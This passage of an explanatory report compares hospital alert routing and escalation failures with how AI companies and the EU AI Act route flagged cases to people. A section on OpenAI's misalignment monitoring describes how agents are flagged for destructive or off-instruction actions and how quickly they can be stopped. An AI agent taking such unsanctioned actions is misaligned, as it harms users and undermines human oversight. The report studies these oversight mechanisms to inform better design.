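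The 30% is a share of clinicians, not of results. A doctor who missed one result in ten years counts the same as one who misses one a month, and neither can report a miss they don't know about. The survey is good evidence that clinicians feel overloaded, but it doesn't measure how often overload delays care.

*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* describes the alert load at two VA sites. One doctor estimated spending two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 alerts a day, or two to three and a half hours in total. The schedule allowed no time for this, and some colleagues came in on weekends. Another doctor counted 150 alerts on a fairly ordinary day.

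Doctors at both sites said many alerts were about events they didn't need to know about. Radiologists at the Houston centre flagged about 150 scans a month for all its clinicians combined. A clinician who gets 63 alerts a day receives 150 alerts in less than three days, so an alert about a possible cancer is easy to overlook.

Complaints are an imperfect guide to problems with alerts because staff can stop paying attention to alerts instead of complaining. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

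More recent counts cover whole inboxes, which hold messages from patients and colleagues as well as test results. The University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* reports that primary care doctors received about 15 messages for every hour they spent seeing patients, and family doctors 17. Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters*, examined American records from 2020 to 2025. HealthExec's *Portal messaging proves ‘an expansion of between-visit care’* reports that patients' messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient a year, while phone calls fell only from 2.33 to 2.20. Over the same period, patients wrote 1.34 billion messages, and clinicians and their staff wrote 3.25 billion. Many of the staff's messages were presumably replies to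 patients, but others went to colleagues' inboxes.

### Whether a team inbox reduces the work

Cutting the messages that staff send each other is one way to reduce the load. Hadeed, Ameling and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the In-Basket*, tried this at an internal medicine clinic in Michigan. The clinic wrote standards for handling common messages and a guide to which role should receive each kind. Each week, it also put one staff member in charge of the inbox on busy days.

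The Gold Card's *Two simple workflow tools cut physician message load by 16%* (2025) reports that monthly messages per full-time physician fell from 1,342 to 954, or 29%. The fall was 16% relative to two control clinics, so roughly half of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Copied messages fell from 4.4% of the total to 1.5%. If physicians' own inboxes had the same proportions, copies accounted for only about 45 of the 388-message reduction.

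Physicians took part in about the same share of patients' message exchanges as before, so the clinic seems to have cut unnecessary messages instead of shifting physicians' work to others. A staff shortage makes this less certain, because physicians had to sort more messages than planned. One complained that the "team" they were supposed to use was a single person without enough time. The trial lasted four months, so it is also unclear whether the habit continued.

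Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that messages going directly to physicians at Penn Family Care fell by about 40% after medical assistants took on more of them. The assistants deal with over 92% of their messages within two business days, compared with 85% for the physicians. The assistants may have easier messages, so this doesn't show that they are faster at the same work.

Corewell Health in Michigan gave physicians' inbox work to advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. In return, it asked the physicians to see one or two more patients, partly to cover the cost, according to *A Michigan system piloted 'inboxologists.' Did it work?* in Becker's Hospital Review. The physicians had fewer messages but not necessarily a shorter day.

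Team inboxes don't always use a pool. In the interviews for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, some practices matched each medical assistant with one physician, which is closer to named routing. One physician's assistant passed on laboratory results to patients and sent the message back to the physician if a patient had more questions. Suppose 40 of a physician's 100 daily messages now go to an assistant first, and the assistant returns 10. The physician then reads 70 messages, but the two of them together read 110. Counting only the physician's messages therefore can't show whether the clinic as a whole did less work.

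Screening can also introduce errors. epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) summarises research on practices where a nurse or medical assistant decides within seconds whether a message needs the doctor. A message's greeting, length and punctuation correlated with whether it reached the intended clinician. AI alerts usually have standard wording, which avoids this bias, but a screener with a few seconds and little knowledge of the patient may still judge an alert by details unrelated to clinical need.

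### Why staff delay a call

Sick patients can wait for help even when nobody is overloaded. Johnston, Arora and colleagues (2014), in *Escalation of care and failure to rescue*, interviewed 41 people at three London hospitals. Of these, 27 were surgeons or first-year surgical trainees and only six were nurses. Most interviewees thought escalation was a problem where they worked. Their most common complaints were unclear protocols and senior surgeons they couldn't reach. Interviewees found mobile phones and direct conversation more effective than hospital pagers.

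According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Failure to Escalate* (2015), some trainees knew whom to call but didn't, either because they feared humiliation or criticism from their seniors or because they were too sure of their own judgement. Limits on working hours had also broken up the surgical teams, so it was sometimes hard to tell who was in charge. An alert sent to a named doctor would fail in such a team for the same reason as at Sunnybrook, where pages went to doctors who had gone home.

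In *Escalation of care in surgery* (2015), Johnston and colleagues then watched surgical wards for 42 hours and drew a diagram of escalation with 33 steps. Thirty surgical staff rated what could go wrong at each step, based on their opinions about risk rather than counts of real failures. A group of safety experts agreed on 18 hazardous failures. The hospitals already had adequate controls for three of these, and the investigators traced the other 15 to outdated communication technology, understaffing and hierarchy.

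A process with 33 steps leaves a lot of room for delay. If every step had to succeed, and each did so 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole process would work only 72% of the time. On real wards, a failed step doesn't always stop the process, because staff can repeat it or work around it. But an alert that goes straight to someone who can treat the patient needs fewer of these steps than one that starts with the bedside nurse.

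*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and focus-group studies covering 599 participants in seven countries. The table lists some of the barriers it found. The last column is an inference about what would change if software alerted a response team directly.

| Reason for not calling | Studies out of 18 | Would a direct alert to the response team help? |
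|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy between staff | 8 | Yes, though the patient's doctor may still object |
| Dismissive response from the team, or none | 8 | No |
| Too few staff | 8 | Partly |
| Fear of a reprimand or of looking foolish | 7 | Yes |
| Belief that the team is too busy | 6 | Only if the team has time |
| Overconfidence | 5 | Yes |
| No clear rule on when or whom to call | 4 | Yes, if the routing rule is right |

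Alerting the bedside nurse would help much less, because the nurse would still have to decide whether to phone, as the charge nurses at Barnes-Jewish had to.

Some of the fear came from experience. One nurse said that colleagues who "get attitude" from the response team don't want to call again. At an American hospital, doctors had yelled at nurses for calling the team to "their" patient. An Irish trainee doctor complained that some nurses phoned anyone at all and then considered their own job done. Nurses and doctors disagreed about who was responsible for the patient after the call, which a rule about who receives the alert doesn't settle.

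Junior staff also worried about taking the blame. Some described telling a senior colleague that a patient was getting worse, seeing nothing happen and then being held responsible when the patient collapsed. Nursing assistants in Singapore wanted a written record that they had told the nurse in charge. An alert log could provide that record by showing who acknowledged each alert.

Sending alerts to the most experienced nurse may not solve the problem. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk*, interviewed 16 British nurses and found that junior nurses deferred to expertise, while senior nurses sometimes managed deteriorating patients themselves instead of calling for help. A senior nurse who receives an AI alert might do the same.

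Clearer escalation rules have had mixed results. *A systematic review to identify the factors that affect failure to rescue* covered five studies of attempts to improve escalation in surgery. Two found significantly fewer intensive care admissions after hospitals introduced escalation protocols, and only one study found lower mortality. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* found that junior doctors were still reluctant to challenge senior decisions after the introduction of Martha's Rule, an English scheme that lets patients and families ask for an urgent review. Staff did, however, describe intensive care as less hierarchical.

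### A central team that phones the bedside nurse

Kaiser's remote nurses contact a response nurse at the hospital. At another American hospital, a central team phoned the patient's own nurse instead. Braun and colleagues (2022) held 28 focus groups with 227 of these nurses about a year after the programme began, and many saw little point in the calls.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Challenges with Early Warning Systems* (2022) describes how the programme worked. Software scored patients using 26 items in their records, and a virtual team of 20 critical care nurses watched for alerts around the clock. When one appeared, a virtual nurse briefly reviewed the chart and phoned the ward. At first the virtual nurses had to call about every alert, but the hospital later let them skip those they judged to be false alarms.

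The ward nurses' main objection was that they already knew about a patient's deterioration when the alert came. They had taken the vital signs themselves and typed them in half an hour to two and a half hours later, so they had often started treatment before the software raised an alert. The phone call then interrupted that treatment. Routing alerts through a virtual nurse could add further delay, because the virtual nurse had to read the chart and sometimes couldn't reach the ward. Nurses also complained of false alarms, missed deteriorations and alerts with no obvious next step.

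Some nurses still liked having a safety net, even though it rarely or never changed what they did. Many appreciated the virtual nurses themselves and sometimes phoned them for advice. But many thought the hospital should have spent the money on more ward staff.

The complaint about duplication depends on who receives the alert, because the same alert might have told the patient's doctor something new. Patient Safety Solutions contrasts the programme with Kaiser's, which gives earlier warnings and fewer alerts. Kaiser also calls a different person, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

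The nurses may have underestimated the programme, because a nuisance call about a patient they were already treating is easier to notice than a call that prevented harm. Staff were more positive where central monitoring gave them new information. In *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time*, patients wore sensors that sent their vital signs to the nurses' station. Nurses valued being able to see trends while away from the bedside, especially for patients just out of surgery.

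### Responders without other duties

Kimberly Dukes, Jacinda Bunch and colleagues led the interview study, mentioned earlier, that linked hospitals' high survival after cardiac arrest to response teams with no competing duties. The University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers identify commonalities among effective rapid response teams* reports that these teams worked closely with bedside nurses before, during and after a call, and that nurses felt free to call the team on their own judgement without fear of reprisal. At the other hospitals, nurses worried about what would happen to them if they called.

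Responders with more free time may be more courteous to the nurses who call them. A responder who has left a sick patient in intensive care has a reason to ask whether the call was necessary, and a nurse who hears this may hesitate next time. If so, a dedicated team could be called earlier as well as respond faster. For an AI system that alerts the team directly, only the faster response would matter.

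The interviews can't show that dedicated staffing caused the better survival. The researchers ranked the hospitals on results from 2012 to 2014 but visited them in 2016 and 2017, and teams may have changed in between. A hospital that can afford responders with no other patients probably also has more staff elsewhere.

A larger study of patient records found no overall benefit from having a doctor who worked only for the rapid response team. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between the presence of dedicated doctors in rapid response systems*, matched 2,981 patients at three South Korean hospitals that had a dedicated intensive care doctor with 2,981 similar patients at six that did not. The risk of death was about the same (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.20), although the dedicated doctors performed many more procedures on the ward.

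Among 278 matched pairs of patients with sepsis, the risk of death was 38% lower with a dedicated doctor (0.62, 0.39 to 0.98). This is plausible because sepsis needs early treatment, but the result comes from one subgroup at three hospitals that may have differed in other ways. The study also tested only whether the doctor was free of other work, so the comparison hospitals could still have had dedicated nurses.

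### How much each reason matters

Interviews are good at revealing reasons that no record contains, such as fear of a senior's temper, but much worse at showing how common those reasons are. In the review by O'Neill and colleagues, fear appeared in seven studies and hierarchy in eight, so they looked almost equally important. But in a survey of Canadian nurses cited in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, 15.4% reported fear of criticism, while 75.9% would call the responsible doctor before the response team. Habit and respect for the usual order may therefore delay more calls than fear does.

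Asking nurses about a particular case soon afterwards gives a better idea of how common each explanation is. For *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, a researcher looked for charts where a patient had met the criteria for closer monitoring or a review but the nurse had recorded no escalation, and asked the nurse why. Of 34 nurses, six hadn't known they should escalate, 13 had chosen not to, and 15 had escalated but forgotten to record it. The charts alone would have suggested that all 34 had failed to escalate. For the most serious warning signs, nurses almost always called as the protocol required.

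A hospital could do the same with AI alerts by asking the recipient about every late response within a day or so. The answers would give a rough upper limit on how many late responses each remedy could prevent. If 40% happened because the recipient was with another patient and 5% because each person had left the alert to somebody else, putting a name on the alert could prevent at most about 5%. The estimate would rely on honest answers, and few people readily admit to leaving a patient to a colleague.

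## How AI companies and laws assign flagged cases to people

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published rules on who receives several kinds of flag, and the European Union has passed a law on who must oversee high-risk AI systems. These documents describe how cases are meant to be routed but include no data on how well the routing works.

### A friend as the named recipient

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May 2026, that can alert a friend or relative when an adult user seems to be at risk of self-harm. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case.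 If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by e-mail, text or app.

Like Kaiser, OpenAI routes alerts in two stages, but the second recipient is a private individual with no professional duty to respond. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour but doesn't say how its reviewers divide the work. A shared queue would make the one-hour target easier to meet. In the earlier example of four reviewers who get 16 alerts an hour, 37% of alerts would take more than an hour from arrival to the end of review with separate queues, compared with 4% with a shared one.

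The target covers only the time before the message goes out. The contact may be asleep or at work, and OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns users not to rely on the feature alone for safety. Each account can have only one contact, and the page mentions no reminder or second recipient if that person doesn't respond. A second contact would provide a backup, unless each left it to the other to help, as bystanders sometimes do.

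The wording of the message might weaken the advantage of having one recipient. OpenAI's sample message tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe and are "part of a broader support network". This is kind and probably fair, but a contact could think that other people have received the same message, when nobody else has.

To protect the user's privacy, the message includes only the general reason for concern and no part of the conversation. Duke's page to its charge nurse is similarly brief, so both recipients have to find out the rest. A friend can phone the user and may notice at once that something is wrong. The user can also call the friend first, because ChatGPT warns the user before the review. That warning could make some users less open with ChatGPT, or lead them to remove their contact, which they can do at any time.

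### Alerts that go to a customer's software

OpenAI also monitors agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that other companies build with its models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. A flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, because the monitor can flag legitimate work. It can also miss problems.

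The customer's system receives a notice containing an identification number and must then fetch the alert, which may give a broad category of concern or no reason at all. The customer decides whether a person sees the alert and who that person is.

Customers set up the alerts separately for each project. A company could send each project's alerts to the engineers who run it, or collect them all in one queue for a security team. If nobody sets up the alerts for a project, nobody receives them. That mistake could go unnoticed for as long as the wrong setting in Houston did, because a project that sends no alerts looks the same as one without problems.

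The customer's server also acknowledges each notice automatically. A company that measured time to acknowledge from these records would appear to respond within seconds, even if no employee had read any alerts. To evaluate its routing, it would have to record when a person opened each alert and what they did next.

The monitor works separately from the agent, so the agent may have finished deleting a file before the alert appears. OpenAI can block further steps if the customer sends requests in a way that lets it follow the conversation from one request to the next. For some other requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the agent. It doesn't use this monitor on requests sent through its Chat Completions interface.

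Suppose an agent makes one wrong change every second and the monitor takes 20 seconds to detect this. If the software then stops the agent automatically, the agent will have made about 20 wrong changes, whoever receives the alert. If a person has to stop it, the total is about 80 when they do so one minute after the alert, and 320 when they take five minutes. The choice between a named person and a shared queue therefore affects the damage mainly when the software can't stop the agent by itself.

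After an automatic stop, a slow response delays the work instead. The delay matters more when the flag was a false alarm, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Someone also has to check that the agent stopped, because an alert confirming that OpenAI registered a block doesn't prove that the agent has halted. A block also doesn't reverse earlier changes.

OpenAI suggests sending the error message from a blocked request to "the user or operator responsible for the task". This person is the closest equivalent of a patient's primary team, because they know what they asked the agent to do and can compare it with what the agent did. OpenAI also advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions. An agent waiting for approval can't cause damage, but a slow approver will also delay harmless tasks.

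### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account.

In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that after the automated flag in June 2025, people reviewed whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The threshold for referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

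The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the suspect's conversations pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary wrote that the company may now consider a referral even if a user has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under these rules, OpenAI would refer the same account. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It had discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. In April,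 chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

British Columbia announced on 21 September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. CP24's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports the central allegation, which no court has tested, that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the national police and the company's leadership refused.

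People who were at the school had filed 30 complaints earlier that month. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that they allege the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the safety investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

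The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Once released, the logs may help show how alarming the flagged conversations were, but they are unlikely to establish who at OpenAI had the final say.

### A dispute over threshold and authority

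According to the Journal, people at OpenAI read the alert, argued about it and decided not to call the police, although some of them pressed for a call. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain why nobody called, even though a dozen people knew about the account. The response wasn't too slow either, because OpenAI made its decision months before the attack. Sending the flag to one named reviewer would probably have led to the same result if that reviewer had to apply the same threshold and defer to the same leaders.

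O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is the best evidence that the threshold mattered. But O'Leary said this after the attack, when the company had a strong incentive to describe its new rules as adequate.

A lower threshold would lead the police to investigate more people who are planning nothing. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and two of those users are planning an attack. If it refers all 1,000, the police hear about both but also investigate the other 998, so the positive predictive value is 0.2%. If it refers only the 20 most explicit cases, and one of the two is among them, the value rises to 5% but the police never hear about the other. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

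British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The B.C. government (2026) has also called for "clear reporting thresholds" across Canada. Under such a rule, companies would no longer choose the threshold, but someone at the company would still have to judge whether a particular conversation crossed it.

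The Journal reports OpenAI as saying that its human reviewers can refer users to the police when they find an imminent risk. It also reports that the company's leaders made the decision in this case. Both could be true if reviewers handle clear cases and leaders settle disputed ones. If British Columbia's allegation is correct, the people who judged the danger lacked the power to act on it, like the junior hospital staff who told a senior colleague about a patient and saw no action taken.

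Responsibility may still have been diffused during the debate, for example if an employee who favoured calling the police felt that raising the concern was enough, but no published account shows this. British Columbia argues that a call could have prevented the attack, but nobody knows whether it would have. The local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

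### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes human oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to build each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. A natural person is a human being rather than a company or other organisation.

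This probably doesn't require one named person for each alert, because the text uses the plural and the same article lets deployers organise their own staff. A charge nurse, a rota or a queue shared by trained reviewers could all comply, as long as everyone who might receive an alert has the skills and authority to deal with it. An inbox that nobody is assigned to watch would be much harder to defend. So would an arrangement in which reviewers can only recommend that someone else stop the system, if that person is usually out of reach.

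For remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. Neither can leave the work to the other, because both must confirm the match. But the second person may still check less carefully after learning that the first has agreed, so it matters that they verify the match separately. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

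Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. The overseer therefore needs either the power to suspend the system or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may include when the system raised an alert but not necessarily when a person opened it, so a deployer that wants to know how well its routing works would need to record that itself.

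None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products the EU already regulates start on 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. A model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients would probably come under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

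### Responsibility without power

A rule that names a responsible person may only determine in advance who gets blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

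Alert routing could easily produce this result. Suppose a company sends every alert about its agents to one engineer, who gets 60 a day and needs 12 minutes for each. Reading them all would take 12 hours. When an overlooked alert leads to harm, the log will record whose alert it was but not that the engineer had no time to read it. The law could add to the pressure. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that how far a person followed instructions will matter if an AI system causes harm and someone questions whether the company complied.

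A shared queue doesn't remove this danger. Staff who lack time or authority can't respond properly to shared alerts either, and whoever opened an alert last may then be blamed. The better reply to Elish's objection is to name only people who have the power to act. Articles 14 and 26 require overseers to have authority, support and the ability to stop the system, but the Act doesn't say how much support is "necessary".

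Before naming a recipient, a company could check whether that person would have the time and authority to handle the alerts. It could multiply the expected number of alerts by the minutes each one takes to see whether the work fits into a shift. It could also run a drill to see whether the person can stop the system without asking permission, and whether someone takes over when they are away. A named recipient who fails these tests is like England's named GPs, who were accountable for their patients' care but did not control who saw those patients.

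Good records can also protect the recipient if they cover every step from the alert to the final decision. If OpenAI had published a record of who recommended a referral and who declined it, much of the argument about authority in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits would be unnecessary. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI instead tells the contact that they are not responsible. That is reasonable for a volunteer, but a company could hardly say it to an employee whose job is to stop a faulty agent.

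### How AI flags differ from ward alerts

The most obvious difference is volume. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. If 300 million people each had one conversation a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 3,000 false alarms daily. If each took 12 minutes to review, they would occupy 75 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Duke's charge nurse gets about ten pages a day, which is few enough for a named person to receive first. A large chatbot company needs a pool of reviewers or more software to screen its flags before they reach a named person.

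The time available to respond also varies much more for AI companies than for hospitals. A ward patient usually gets worse over hours, so hospitals can set one response standard for most alerts. An AI agent can do serious damage in seconds, while the attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the flag. Even the quickest person may be too slow to stop an agent, so an automatic stop matters more than who receives the alert. When the flag concerns a possible attack, there may be time to consult several people, and making a good decision matters more than saving a few minutes. A company that sends both kinds of flag to the same queue, with the same deadline, will probably handle one of them badly.

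AI flags are also more likely than alerts about hospital patients to share a cause, because one badly written instruction can affect every agent that uses it. If 200 agents shared the instruction and each triggered an alert, a rota that divided the alerts among ten engineers would give each engineer 20, or four hours' work. Each engineer might treat those 20 as separate problems, and nobody would see all 200. It would be better to group the alerts and give them all to one person, who could correct the instruction once. However, an unrelated fault that happened at the same moment might be overlooked in the group.

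When a banned user opens a new account, neither a named owner nor a shared queue helps unless the software links the new account to the old one. OpenAI had a system for finding users who returned after a ban, but it missed the attacker's second account.

Finally, people who review flagged conversations have fewer ways to check an alert than hospital staff do. The nurse at Duke Raleigh can look at the patient, repeat a measurement and ask the ward staff what has changed. The reviewer has mostly text, which may be fiction, a joke or a plan. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the conversations, and the police knew about the guns and the earlier visits to the home. If OpenAI had passed on the flag, the same people would have had both pieces of information. When the alert is about an agent, the closest equivalent to examining the patient is to read a full record of the agent's actions and talk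 to the person who gave it the task. OpenAI advises customers to keep such records themselves, since its alerts contain no transcript and don't add up to a complete history.
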